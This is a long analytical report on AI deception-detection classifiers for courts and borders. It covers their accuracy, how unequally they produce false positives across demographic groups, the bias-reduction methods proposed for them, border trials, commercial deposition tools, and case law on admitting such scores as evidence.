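Accuracy averaged 62.58% when training and test clips came from the same country, and 57.69% when the countries differed. These figures don't justify the confidence with which Huang and colleagues concluded that the system had learned signs of lying specific to each culture and could still generalise well to others.

Two thirds of the clips in each country show liars, so a program that always answered "deceptive" would score 66.7% on the full collection, higher than any of the 16 results in the table. The paper does not report the mix of lies and truths in each test. However, the tests within each country used three-fold cross-validation, which normally tests every clip once, so the same program would score about 66.7% overall on those tests even if the mix varied between folds.

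The tests between countries are less clear. The three Vietnamese results correspond to 38, 37 and 36 correct answers out of 66, which suggests that the team used all the clips. If so, always answering "deceptive" would have scored higher, with 44 correct.

The German results don't fit the same explanation. The system trained on American clips had an accuracy of 59.5% and an F1 score of 52.1% on the German ones. If two thirds of the German clips were lies and F1 measured how well the system caught them, that accuracy would require an F1 of at least 56%. Either the German test had a different mix of lies and truths, the team calculated F1 differently, or one of the figures is wrong.

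A system that scores below 66.7% may still have learned something. If the American tests kept the two-to-one mix and F1 was calculated for lies, the system caught about 73% of liars but also wrongly flagged about 51% of truthful contestants, which is still better than guessing.

The drop of about five points between countries may not be due to culture either. Each national show has its own language, studio, cameras and editing, and the training sets differ greatly in size. The system trained on American clips did slightly better on Bulgarian clips than the one trained on Bulgarian clips. With only 51 Bulgarian and 66 Vietnamese clips, chance alone could move a result by 12 or 13 points in either direction.

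Huang and colleagues also report that American contestants moved their hands more and Vietnamese contestants paused for longer. DecepGPT relied mainly on video for the Americans and on sound for the Vietnamese. But these comparisons between countries don't separate liars from truth-tellers within each one. If honest Vietnamese contestants also pause for longer, a system trained elsewhere to treat pauses as a sign of lying would label them as liars more often.

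### The missing error rates

Searches have found no studies that report a deception classifier's false positive rate by race, culture or disability. The searches were limited, so such a study may exist, but there is no established body of evidence for a court to consult.

T4-Deception reports separate results for four countries, but not false positive rates. Those rates can't be reliably calculated from the published scores because the German figures are inconsistent.

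Van der Zee and colleagues had the information needed to compare error rates by culture, but their paper gives only the total. Their rule based on total movement wrongly classed nine of the 45 truthful interviewees as liars, a false positive rate of 20%. If a third of the truth-tellers were British, as in the whole sample, the errors could have been three of 15 British and six of 30 South Asian truth-tellers, or 20% of each group. They could also have been one British and eight South Asian truth-tellers, or 7% and 27%.

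Poppe, van der Zee and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception*, reanalysed the same recordings and tested their classifiers on people left out of training. The classifiers were more than 65% accurate, compared with 53% for human judges. The researchers chose not to examine culture or gender, partly to keep the sample large enough and partly because the earlier study had found no cultural difference in total movement. Even if cultural groups move the same amount on average, the classifiers could still misjudge truthful people in one group more often than in another.

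A convincing test would need many more people than T4-Deception, which has 22 truthful contestants from Vietnam and 17 from Bulgaria. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 30%, researchers would need about 290 truthful people in each group.

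## Which methods are proposed to reduce the bias, and do they work?

Developers have proposed balancing the training clips, changing the model, setting different thresholds for different people, and having a human review the verdict. Each can remove one source of bias. But there is no good evidence that any of them makes a deception classifier equally unlikely to misjudge honest people in every group, and some reduce accuracy that is already too low.

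### Balanced data

Developers can balance training data by giving each group the same proportion of lies and truths. In the Real-life Trial dataset of courtroom clips, keeping 27 lies and 27 truths from women and 12 of each from men would stop the speaker's sex from predicting the label, but it would also shrink the dataset from 121 clips to 78.

Balancing removes that shortcut but not other causes of unequal errors. Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, liars may look away more than truth-tellers. A classifier trained on it could then accuse honest people more often if they belong to a group that tends to look away.

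*LegalEye* (2025) describes a courtroom system that relies on balanced data. It judges testimony from the face, voice and words, with separate models for English, Spanish and Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. The researchers collected clips of 255 English speakers, 109 Spanish speakers and 112 Tagalog speakers, mostly from YouTube. The English collection has roughly equal numbers of Black, White and Hispanic speakers, and each group makes up a similar share of the truthful and deceptive clips. The researchers also aimed for equal numbers of men and women under each label.

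The team sensibly merged the 121 Real-life Trial clips into 56, one for each speaker, so the system could not score well by recognising someone from its training data. But they don't describe keeping clips from the same trial together, so the same courtroom could still appear in both training and testing.

The reported accuracy is 97% for English, 85% for Spanish and 86% for Tagalog, and facial data contributed most to it. In five-fold testing, the English model that used only the face had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on lies and on truths) of 98.6%. The English model for words reached 62.6%, and the one for voice reached 79.9%.

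An accuracy of 98.6% from faces is hard to believe. If the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, that accuracy requires an effect size of about 4.4, but the largest effect for a visible sign in DePaulo and colleagues' figures was 0.39. Something other than lying probably separates the two sets of clips.

One reason for doubt is that the labels come from verdicts. The team labelled statements on unrelated topics as deceptive if the speaker was later found guilty, reasoning that a guilty person making normal conversation is hiding an emotion. A guilty man who accurately describes his job would count as lying. A system that matches nearly all of these labels can't be responding only to false statements. It may have learned to recognise convicted people, or the kind of video in which they appear.

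The team cites research suggesting that about 6% of convictions leading to imprisonment are later overturned. If 6% of the clips labelled deceptive showed honest people, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of at most 97% against those labels. The English face model scored higher. The error rate in these cases may be lower, but a model can match verdicts this closely without detecting lies.

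Balancing the dataset can't correct labels based on biased verdicts either. *LegalEye* acknowledges that racial bias affects trial outcomes and that its dataset reflects this. If juries wrongly convict Black defendants more often than White ones, a larger share of Black defendants' honest denials will be labelled "deceptive", even when both groups have the same number of clips under each label.

Editing is another possible source of error, because the people who found the clips also cropped them and knew which were labelled as lies. The team argues that this could not have influenced the data because cropping involved no subjective judgement. But someone has to decide how tightly to frame a face, and the size of a face in the picture affects how well OpenFace measures it. If an editor unknowingly framed convicted people more tightly, the classifier could have relied on that difference instead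 of signs of lying. The team could test this by having people who don't know the labels prepare the clips again.

The team may also have made the measurements less fair by running OpenFace on separate frames, which was faster than running it on video. OpenFace corrects for a person's usual appearance by comparing frames from the same recording, so single images probably don't get this correction. Without it, a naturally low brow looks like a frown in every frame.

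Only 13 of the English speakers are Asian, too few even to check for bias, and the team advises caution about results for Asian people. If all 13 were truthful and the system flagged none of them, its false positive rate for Asian speakers could still be as high as 21%.

The team claims that balancing helped reduce demographic bias, but it breaks down its results only by language. To support the claim, it would have to report false positive rates for each group and compare them with those of the same model trained on unbalanced data. Its explanations of the results also conflict. It attributes the English face model's success to the diversity of the English speakers, and the Tagalog face model's success to the similarity of the Tagalog speakers.

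### Separate models for men and women

If lying looks different in men and women, a classifier trained on both may work poorly for both. Crocket, Oshea and Khan (2020), in *Automated Deception Detection of Males and Females From Non-Verbal Facial Micro-Gestures*, tested this on people doing a truthful or a deceptive role-play. They trained classifiers on men only, on women only and on both, using 86,584 one-second examples in all.

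The mixed classifier put both sexes at a disadvantage, which is some evidence for using a separate model for each sex. However, the researchers found no striking disadvantage beyond what the number of examples from each sex would explain. The comparison is informative only if no participant appeared in both training and testing. Otherwise, the classifiers could recognise individual people, which is easier for a single-sex model because it has fewer people to tell apart.

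Using a separate model for each demographic group requires a lot of data and a decision about which model to use for each witness. Dividing the 255 English speakers in *LegalEye* by two sexes and four ethnic groups would leave an average of 32 people per model, and six or seven in each of the two Asian groups. There is no obvious model to use for a witness who fits more than one category or none. Separate models also don't guarantee equal treatment, because a model trained only on women can still have a higher false positive rate than one trained only on men.

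### Removing identity

A developer can instead try to hide who the person is. *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction* (Ngô, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes each face with 257 numbers: 160 for the face's shape and skin colour, 27 for the lighting, 64 for the expression, and six for the head's angle and position.

The team used two neural networks to estimate these numbers, one for face shape, skin colour and lighting, and the other for expression and head pose. The researchers trained the networks together to rebuild the original picture from all the numbers, penalising any differences. They gave the deception classifier only features from the expression and pose network.

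The system was 68% accurate on 116 courtroom clips when tested on people left out of training. The other automatic methods in the comparison scored between 47 and 59%. These systems are old, but the study is useful because it reports results for men and women separately. So does a 2018 version by Ngô and colleagues, which also gave the classifier the identity numbers. The table shows the number of clips flagged as deceptive, calculated from the accuracy, precision and hit rate published for each sex.

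| Clips flagged as deceptive | Identity kept (2018) | Identity removed (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Men telling the truth | 10 of 24 (42%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| Women telling the truth | 4 of 18 (22%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Men lying | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Women lying | 27 of 35 (77%) | 34 of 44 (77%) |

The version that kept identity wrongly flagged men more often, and the version that removed it wrongly flagged women more often. A system described as "identity unbiased" can therefore still have quite different error rates for men and women. But these figures don't show that removing identity made the system less fair to women, because the samples are small enough for chance to explain either gap, and the two versions used different networks and different selections of clips.

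The system's overall accuracy also gives no reason to think it had escaped the dataset's bias. It was right on 79 of the 116 clips used in 2021, while calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would have been right on 78. The system wasn't simply following that rule, since it flagged lies more often than truths within each sex.

Removing skin colour and face shape may not hide a person's sex, because men and women may also move their faces differently. The classifier also received internal features from the expression and pose network, which could contain information about identity that the network's final output omits. Researchers could check by training another program to predict sex from the remaining features, as Mambreyan and Punskaya did with ordinary video features. If it succeeds, the deception classifier can still base its judgments on sex.

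Ngô and colleagues also tested their method on low-stakes lies. They filmed 312 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, who each described one picture they had seen and one they had not. Accuracy was 54% for English speakers and 52% for Dutch speakers, about the same as the 51.6% that human judges achieved with both video and sound.

### Aligning different collections

Some researchers try to make a classifier ignore differences between collections of recordings, such as lighting, camera angle and background noise. This could help a witness whose video looks different from the training clips.

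Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, used this method to take second place in the 2025 competition, with 60.4% accuracy. They adjusted their network so that its features varied together in similar ways across the collections. They also trained a second network to tell whether a clip came from the training collections or the target collection, and trained the main network to prevent this.

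The final test in their paper used clips from the DOLOS game-show collection and another called MDPE. The team lists both among its training collections, so the test setting may have been more familiar to the system than a new courtroom would be.

This method needs unlabelled recordings from the place where the system will be used. A court would have to supply video of many past witnesses, though it wouldn't have to know which of them had lied.

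Alignment can also cause false accusations if lies are more common in the training clips than in court. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every statement in a training set where half are lies. If alignment makes the features of court testimony match those of the training set exactly, the classifier will flag half the testimony too. If only ten of every 100 court answers are lies, at least 40 of the 50 flagged answers must be true. Alignment is less complete in practice, but a developer would need to know how common lies are in court to be sure of avoiding the problem.

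Guo and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need recordings from the new setting. While training a network, they favoured changes to its internal settings that would reduce errors on several collections at once, on the theory that these changes are more likely to work elsewhere.

The method raised average accuracy by 0.12 to 1.26 percentage points, depending on the inputs. Its best average was 59.69%, lower than the 60.78% the team got by simply training on one collection after another. An earlier form, which did not treat sound and pictures separately, reduced accuracy for three of the four input combinations.

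They also tested the opposing-network idea, which helped some networks that used face images but reduced the accuracy of the one that used action units, gaze and apparent emotion. The example system that Zhu and colleagues gave entrants to the 2026 competition still used the team's method of favouring shared adjustments.

Alignment trains the network to ignore which collection a clip came from. Each collection contains people from several demographic groups, so even a large gain in average accuracy would not show that alignment reduces demographic bias. A developer could apply the same technique to ethnicity or sex, but would need to know the group of each person in the training data.

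### Thresholds and personal baselines

A simpler method keeps the same classifier but changes the rule that turns its scores into verdicts. In an invented example, a system gives true statements an average score of 0 and lies an average of 1.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags 29% of true statements and 71% of lies as deceptive, which is about as accurate as the best systems are on unfamiliar recordings.

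Group A's scores are as described. In group B, a habit unrelated to lying, such as looking away, raises every score by 0.4. The same threshold then flags 44% of group B's true statements. The table compares some possible remedies.

| Rule | A: truths flagged | A: lies flagged | B: truths flagged | B: lies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.55 for everyone | 29% | 71% | 44% | 83% |
| Threshold of 0.55 for A and 0.95 for B | 29% | 71% | 29% | 71% |
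| Threshold of 0.95 for everyone | 17% | 56% | 29% | 71% |
| Subtract one personal baseline, then use 0.55 | 35% | 65% | 35% | 65% |

The separate threshold for group B works perfectly in this example because we know that the shift is exactly 0.4 and who belongs to each group. A court wouldn't know either of these things, and someone would have to classify each witness by ethnicity, disability or whatever else defined the groups. A member of group A who was wrongly given group B's threshold would have only a 56% chance of being flagged when lying.

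To estimate the shift, a developer needs data from many honest people in each group. The T4-Deception game-show collection has 17 truthful Bulgarian contestants. With that many people, the margin of error for the average score would be about 0.48 either way, which is larger than the shift the developer is trying to correct. Even a correct average would not suit everyone in the group, because some people would have the habit much more than others.

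A personal baseline adjusts for a witness's habits without assigning her to a group. The system records her making a statement known to be true, then subtracts that statement's score from the scores of her later answers. If her habits add 0.4 to both the baseline and a later score, the subtraction removes the shift.

The drawback is that the baseline is also uncertain. If it varies as much as any other score, and independently of it, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2, or about 1.41. The average gap between lies and truths is still 1.1, so accuracy falls from 71% to 65%. The false positive rate for group B falls from 44% to 35%, but group A's rises from 29% to 35%.

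More baseline recordings would help. Averaging four gives an accuracy of 69%, and ten gives 70%. The witness would have to make that many statements of known truth, under similar conditions, before giving evidence.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that none of the ordinary variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. If a share *s* of the variance does, the standard deviation after subtracting one baseline is

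√( 2 × (1 − *s*) )

Accuracy stays at 71% when *s* is 0.5 and rises to 81% when *s* is 0.8. One baseline therefore improves overall accuracy only if lasting differences between people account for more than half of the variance in scores.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model or baseline fitted to one person keeps working over time. The models that Tsuchiya and colleagues trained on individual students still worked in a later session with the same students. But in Shuster and colleagues' electrode experiment, some people's lies showed in one facial muscle at first and in a different one later in the same session, so a baseline recorded in the morning might not suit the same person that afternoon.

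Finding a fair baseline is harder. A witness's true answers about her name and job could serve as one, but those questions are much less stressful than an accusation of lying. If hostile questioning raises an honest person's score by 0.4 above her calm baseline, the system will flag 46% of her true answers. Using that baseline would remove the bias caused by her habits but add one caused by cross-examination.

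### Equalised odds

To judge whether any of these methods has made a system fair, developers need a definition of fairness. Equalised odds is a common one, and it requires the hit rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group:

P(flagged, given a true statement in group A) = P(flagged, given a true statement in group B)

P(flagged, given a lie in group A) = P(flagged, given a lie in group B)

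The single threshold in the example fails both conditions because it flags honest people more often in group B and misses liars more often in group A. The separate thresholds and the personal baseline satisfy both conditions, although the personal baseline is less accurate.

A useless classifier can also satisfy equalised odds. A program that ignores the video and flags 30% of statements at random has a hit rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 30% in every group. Equalised odds must therefore be considered together with accuracy.

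Among Dutch speakers in the museum test by Ngô and colleagues, the system treated men and women fairly equally but could barely distinguish lies from truths. It flagged about 67% of men's lies and 64% of their true descriptions, compared with about 64% of women's lies and 60% of their true descriptions.

The same problem arises in face verification, where software decides whether two pictures show the same person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine models and found that inaccurate ones can look fair because they make many errors in every group.

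The most accurate model in the main test, FaceLLM-8B, had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 33.7% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Yet Qwen2-VL-2B looked fairer on the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally errors fall on different groups, with 0 meaning equality. Its score across four ethnic groups was 0.059, compared with 0.092 for FaceLLM-8B.

How biased a system appears also depends on the measure used. Measured in percentage points, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest false match rates, at two points. But when error rates are low, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. A supplier could truthfully advertise whichever measure made its product look better, so a court needs the error rates for each group.

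Equalised odds does not make a "deceptive" verdict equally reliable for everyone, because reliability also depends on the base rate of lying. If lies are rarer in one group's testimony, a larger share of the accusations against that group will be false.

Checking equalised odds also requires knowing who lied, and labels based on trial verdicts can hide the errors the check is meant to find. If a jury wrongly convicts a man and researchers label his sister's honest testimony in his defence a lie, a system that flags her is scored as correct. When such labelling mistakes are more common for one group, an audit can show equal false positive rates even though honest people in that group are flagged more often.

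### Giving no score

A system could decline to judge when it is unsure. In the earlier example, it might give no verdict for scores between 0.05 and 1.05. It would then flag 15% of group A's true statements as lies, down from 29%, and 26% of group B's, down from 44%. Both groups would face fewer false accusations, but group B's risk would rise relative to group A's, from about one and a half times as high to about one and three quarters.

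About a third of group A's statements would receive no verdict. Among the rest, accuracy would be 78% with equal numbers of lies and truths. A developer who published only the 78% figure would make the system look better without improving its ability to detect lies.

The case is stronger for withholding a score when the camera can't measure the face properly. If a witness's glasses hide her brow or the tracker can't follow her eyes, giving no score is more honest than inventing one. But such failures may be more common in some groups, and a court that sees scores for most witnesses might become suspicious of a witness without one. The system should report the technical reason, and the court should not treat the missing score as evidence about her.

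### Written explanations

Explanations are supposed to let people notice when a system has gone wrong. DecepGPT writes reports listing the cues behind its verdicts, and the *LegalEye* team plans to add SHAP values, which show how much each measurement moved a score above or below the average. For example, if the average score is 0.50 and a witness scores 0.62, SHAP might attribute 0.09 of the difference to a lowered brow and 0.03 to a higher voice.

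Knowing how much each measurement contributed to the score could expose some errors. If a lowered brow accounts for most of the score, counsel can ask whether the witness always looks like that. A developer can also find out whether the model relies on a shortcut, for example if the most influential measurement depends on how tightly editors cropped the clips.

SHAP values show how the model reached its score, but they aren't evidence that a lowered brow indicates lying. They also depend on accurate measurements. If the software records wrinkles as a frown, the explanation will list a frown as grounds for suspicion. A lawyer may then find the verdict more convincing because it comes with a specific reason, even though that reason is false.

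### Human override

Developers often suggest that a person should make the final decision. Khan and colleagues, for example, say that systems like theirs should be used only with a human in the loop. This protects an honest witness only if the person can recognise when the machine has wrongly classified a statement as a lie.

The best evidence on how people use a lie detector's advice comes from *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then trained a language model to tell them apart. The model was 67% accurate overall, but it correctly classified only 53% of the true statements and flagged the rest as false.

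Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer, and knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some were not offered the algorithm's prediction, some always saw it, and some could buy it for five pence. The table shows how often they accused the writers. The last two columns were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

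| Who decided | All writers accused | Truthful writers accused | Lying writers accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 19% | 23% | 16% |
| People who always saw its prediction | 30% | 24% | 37% |
| People who could buy its prediction | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| The algorithm alone | 64% | 47% | 81% |

Human review seemed to work fairly well when everyone saw the prediction. People caught more than twice as many lies as without the algorithm, while false accusations hardly increased. They achieved this by often ignoring the algorithm. When it classified a statement as false, only 40% made an accusation.

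By contrast, when people chose to buy the prediction and the algorithm labelled a statement false, 85% accused the writer. Overall, these 160 buyers made 93 accusations and 93 correct judgements, which means that they accused exactly as many truthful writers as they cleared. A truthful writer therefore had a 50% chance of being accused by a buyer, compared with 23% when nobody had the algorithm's help.

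Receiving the prediction seems to have made the buyers much more willing to accuse, since they were not clearly more suspicious to begin with. In a fourth group, people could request a prediction, but the researchers withheld it. Those who asked made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is a concern for courts because someone has to choose to use a lie detector. A lawyer who pays for an analysis of a deposition is more like the participants who bought a prediction than those who were simply shown one. The comparison is loose, however, because the participants read short written statements online, had little at stake, could not ask questions and had to guess how reliable the algorithm was. Judges who hear all the evidence and know the error rates might be more careful, or they might give more weight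 to a system the court had approved.

The experiment didn't test whether reviewers correct errors that fall mainly on one group. A reviewer watching the video may share the machine's bias, although Lim and colleagues' observers mostly lost their bias once they thought the speaker was autistic. A reviewer who knows about a witness's disability, interpreter or second monitor may therefore be able to correct a mistake, but one who has only the video and a score of 0.62 has little information for doing so.

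## Where have such systems been used, and what do courts and laws allow?

Border agencies have tried machines that judge whether travellers are lying, but no trial seems to have led to routine use. Companies now sell American lawyers software that analyses a witness's face and voice. A judge in the United States or Canada would probably refuse to admit a deception score as evidence, but few rules stop a lawyer from using one to plan questions.

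### Borders and airports

iBorderCtrl was an EU research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and cost about €4.5 million. A traveller answered questions from an animated border guard over a webcam, and software from Manchester Metropolitan University scored the traveller's face for signs of deception. Human guards would then use the score to decide how closely to check that person. The project ran pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

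In the developers' early test, about 30 people acted out truthful or deceptive interviews about packing a suitcase. The software was right roughly three quarters of the time, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the system marked four of her answers as false. One person's result can't establish an error rate, but hers is consistent with the accuracy found in the early test.

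Outsiders could not examine the system properly. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU agency that funded it for access to the project's internal reports. The EU courts let the agency withhold much of the material to protect commercial interests and rejected his final appeal in 2023. A witness who wanted to challenge a commercial product could face the same obstacle.

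AVATAR, developed at the University of Arizona, is a kiosk with an animated interviewer, a camera, a microphone and an eye tracker. The US Department of Homeland Security helped to pay for it. The developers tested it at Nogales, on the Mexican border, with volunteers from a trusted-traveller programme, and later at Bucharest airport. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, told CNBC in 2018 that its accuracy was usually 60 to 75% and sometimes 80%. Real travellers rarely confess to lying, so developers can use a border trial to check that the kiosk runs smoothly, but not to measure how many liars it misses.

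The largest programme, SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), used people instead of software. Officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) watched airport passengers for suspicious behaviour. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the officers used 94 criteria, including micro-expressions, and the programme cost US$900 million between 2007 and 2013.

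The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2010 that the TSA had introduced SPOT nationwide before validating its scientific basis. Between May 2004 and August 2008, officers sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening, and police arrested 1,083 of them, or about seven in every 1,000. The auditors could not tell whether any of those arrested was a terrorist.

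A 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that SPOT picked out high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. The auditors found flaws in the study's design and data, and in 2013 they recommended limiting the programme's funding. The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs. In 2017 the auditors found that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them.

SPOT's record shows that an agency can pay for a method for a long time without knowing whether it works. The officers saw each arrest as a success, but they rarely learned whom they had missed. The record doesn't show how well a machine would do, since a camera may detect things that an officer in a busy terminal misses.

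### What companies offer lawyers

Lexitas, a US litigation-services company, offers a program called Deposition Insights+. According to Lexitas' *Can AI Really Read a Witness?* (2025), the program can extract up to 30,000 features from the video, sound and words of a deposition, including eye and mouth movements, breathing and pauses. It gives each answer a positive score and a negative score, both from 0 to 100, and builds a personality profile of the witness.

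The company says the program doesn't label anyone truthful or deceitful. But its chief innovation officer, Jason Primuth, says that people's behaviour changes when they fabricate or minimise, and that the program alerts lawyers to these changes. A lawyer who reads that explanation could easily take a high negative score as a sign of lying.

If each of the 30,000 features counts as unusual 1% of the time, about 300 will be unusual in an average answer, whether or not the witness is lying. Combining the features into one score could reduce this problem, but Lexitas gives no error rates to show that it does.

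Lexitas compares each witness only with her own behaviour that day, and argues that this makes cultural differences in eye contact irrelevant. But a personal baseline can't correct for behaviour that changes with the question. If a witness lowers her eyes only when a man asks about her marriage, or hesitates only over technical words in her second language, the program may report the change as stress.

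U.S. Legal Support's *AI Witness Analysis* describes tools that work on both live depositions and recordings. They can flag micro-expressions, emotional reactions, evasive wording and contradictions between transcripts. The company cautions that the tools "don't determine truthfulness" and that their analysis may not always be admissible.

Contradictions are the most useful item on that list because a lawyer can check them. If the software finds that a witness gave two dates for the same meeting, the lawyer can read both passages aloud and ask her to explain, but can do nothing comparable with a micro-expression.

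*Using Artificial Intelligence for Demeanour Evidence*, an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, discusses a different method. The Toronto psychologist Kang Lee developed software that uses ordinary video to detect changes in blood flow under the skin. Lee said in a 2016 talk that it could detect lies with about 85% accuracy. The software has to separate the effect of blood from that of melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, so a court would need evidence that it works equally well on every skin colour. The article suggests that lawyers could use such software when they take on clients, prepare witnesses or look for statements to question, even if no court would admit the results.

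Similar systems have been proposed for international arbitration. In HKA's *Duchenne Smile; A.I. Deception Detection* (2021), David McIntyre, an engineer who gives expert evidence, described systems designed to analyse witnesses on video calls. He found many claims from suppliers but few convincing independent studies, and concluded that nobody could yet rely on the technology. He also suggested that remote hearings might lead to better decisions if people paid less attention to a witness's appearance.

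The suppliers' own pages show that these products are on the market. The pages don't name a case in which anyone used one, so we can't tell from them how common such use is. A lawyer who uses a score to plan a cross-examination usually has no reason to tell the other side.

### How courts treat demeanour

Courts have long treated a witness's demeanour as evidence of honesty. Appeal judges are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of who was honest, because the trial judge watched the witnesses and the appeal judges have only a transcript. In a Scottish appeal in 1919, Lord Shaw included "the turns of an eyelid" among the impressions that print cannot reproduce.

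The best-known recent criticism of judging honesty from demeanour came from Lord Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, in *Would you believe it?* (Leggatt, 2022). He began by polling an audience of about 200 at a family law conference, and 85% said that demeanour may offer important information about honesty.

Leggatt first argues that this belief is a claim about facts, so centuries of legal precedent can't make it true. He then cites Bond and DePaulo's average accuracy of 54% for human judges. In 2008, Bond and DePaulo tested whether this average hides some excellent judges of character, and found that individual skill explained almost none of the difference between observers. In 88 studies, the gap between the most and least accurate observers averaged 44.38 percentage points, while chance alone would have produced a gap of 44.18.

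People differ a great deal in how honest they look. According to Leggatt, how honest a speaker seemed had more than twice as much influence on whether observers believed them as whether they were telling the truth. When the psychologist Tim Levine showed observers videos of people speaking, the observers were typically right 70 to 80% of the time about people whose manner matched their honesty and 30 to 40% of the time about people whose manner didn't. Experienced US government agents believed 85% of the liars who had an honest manner.

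For some witnesses, these results make demeanour a worse guide than a coin toss, which is equally likely to be wrong about everyone. A judge who relies on demeanour will repeatedly disbelieve the same honest people because they happen to look dishonest.

Other judges defend the practice. In *R v N.S.* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a woman could wear a niqab, which leaves only the eyes visible, while testifying that she had been sexually assaulted. The majority found a strong connection between seeing a witness's face and a fair trial, and would not set it aside "absent compelling evidence". Neither side had called an expert on the question.

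One argument for keeping demeanour is that it helps lawyers cross-examine. A lawyer who sees a witness flinch at a question can ask another, and a document may confirm or disprove the answer. Most of Leggatt's evidence doesn't defeat this argument, because the flinch only has to suggest a question, and the judge need not treat it as proof. A software score could be useful in the same limited way. But if the software often flags honest answers, it will waste counsel's time and may lead counsel to harass an honest witness.

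Another argument is that sudden changes reveal more than a witness's general manner. The Canadian court quoted a New Zealand judge's description of witnesses who become flustered at a particular point or look as if they had hoped not to be asked something. Lexitas makes much the same argument for comparing a witness's manner at different times. But an honest witness may also hope not to be asked about an affair, a debt or a mistake at work.

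Judges also need some way to decide between two opposing accounts when no document settles the matter. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales accepted in 2021 that, in such cases, a judge can consider the impression a witness makes, allowing for the pressure of giving evidence. Leggatt would reply that this impression is a poor guide even when there is no better evidence. Judges can still compare the accounts with each other and with what is known about the events.

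English judges still differ in how much they rely on demeanour. In July 2022, a few days apart, two family judges each had to decide whether a father had injured his baby. One warned herself against drawing conclusions from demeanour. The other seems to have given substantial weight to her impression that the father was honest.

Leggatt's argument doesn't by itself rule out machines, because most of his evidence is about human observers and software might measure something that people can't see. A supporter could add that courts already accept human judgements that are right 54% of the time, so they should welcome a system that is right 70%. Slaw suggests that courts tolerate errors by judges and juries but would probably find a machine's known error rate hard to accept.

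That would be a double standard if the machine were more accurate on witnesses. But the 70% comes from the best results on collections of video clips, and nobody has shown that rate for people under cross-examination. The judge also has the witness's words, the documents and everyone else's testimony, so the useful comparison is between a judge with all that evidence and the same judge who also has the machine's score.

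A score may have one advantage over a trial judge's impression of a witness, which an appeal court can't inspect. The appeal court could check the score if the trial court kept the recording, the measurements and the version of the software that produced it.

### Would a judge admit the score?

No leading case seems to deal with a deception score calculated from video of a witness's face, and the closest precedents concern other lie detectors. A trial judge may have ruled on such a score without publishing the decision, and lawyers can use the software without offering the result as evidence.

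American courts have dealt with lie detection tests for more than a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington, D.C., refused to admit a test based on changes in blood pressure because scientists did not generally accept it. Some states, including New York, still use general acceptance as their main standard for new scientific evidence.

Federal courts and many states use a broader test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). A judge considers whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the relevant field accept it. The judge weighs these factors together, so failing one does not automatically exclude the evidence.

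A deception classifier would do reasonably well on the first two, because researchers can test it on recordings and have published many such tests. But peer-reviewed results can still be wrong. A supplier would also have to show that the research concerned its own product, since a test of one classifier is weak evidence about another that uses different measurements and training clips.

The error rate would be a much bigger obstacle. The 97% accuracy that LegalEye's developers reported for English speakers, which a party might cite, measures agreement with labels drawn largely from verdicts. The court needs the false positive rate in conditions like those of the case, and some idea of how common lies are.

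There are also no generally accepted standards for the camera angle, the lighting, the threshold or the length of an answer. As for acceptance, psychologists who study lying still disagree about whether high-stakes lies show in the face.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these factors to another new kind of lie detector in *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health-care fraud, wanted to use brain scans as evidence that he had told the truth. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude them. The method had been tested and peer-reviewed, but nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and scientists had not generally accepted it for real cases.

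Semrau's own expert also conceded that the scans couldn't show whether he had answered any particular question truthfully. A score for each answer would overcome that objection only if the supplier had tested the scoring on answers that researchers knew to be true or false.

In 2018 Converus announced that a New Mexico trial court had admitted a result from its EyeDetect test, which tracks people's eyes and pupils while they read statements on a screen and mark them true or false. New Mexico is unusual in having a rule that allows polygraph evidence under certain conditions. EyeDetect is also a structured test that a person agrees to take, so the ruling offers little support for analysing a video of ordinary testimony.

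Even a very accurate lie detector could be inadmissible under the reasoning of the Supreme Court of Canada. When the court rejected polygraph evidence in 1987, it objected mainly that the machine would take over the job of judges and juries. In a later case, Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that jurors who simply accepted an expert's opinion on credibility would be abandoning their duty.

Similarly, American courts generally don't let an expert testify that another witness is telling the truth. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court upheld a complete ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that scientists and courts remained divided over its reliability. A supplier could try to avoid these restrictions by presenting a score as a measure of "stress", but the opposing lawyer could then question whether stress is related to honesty.

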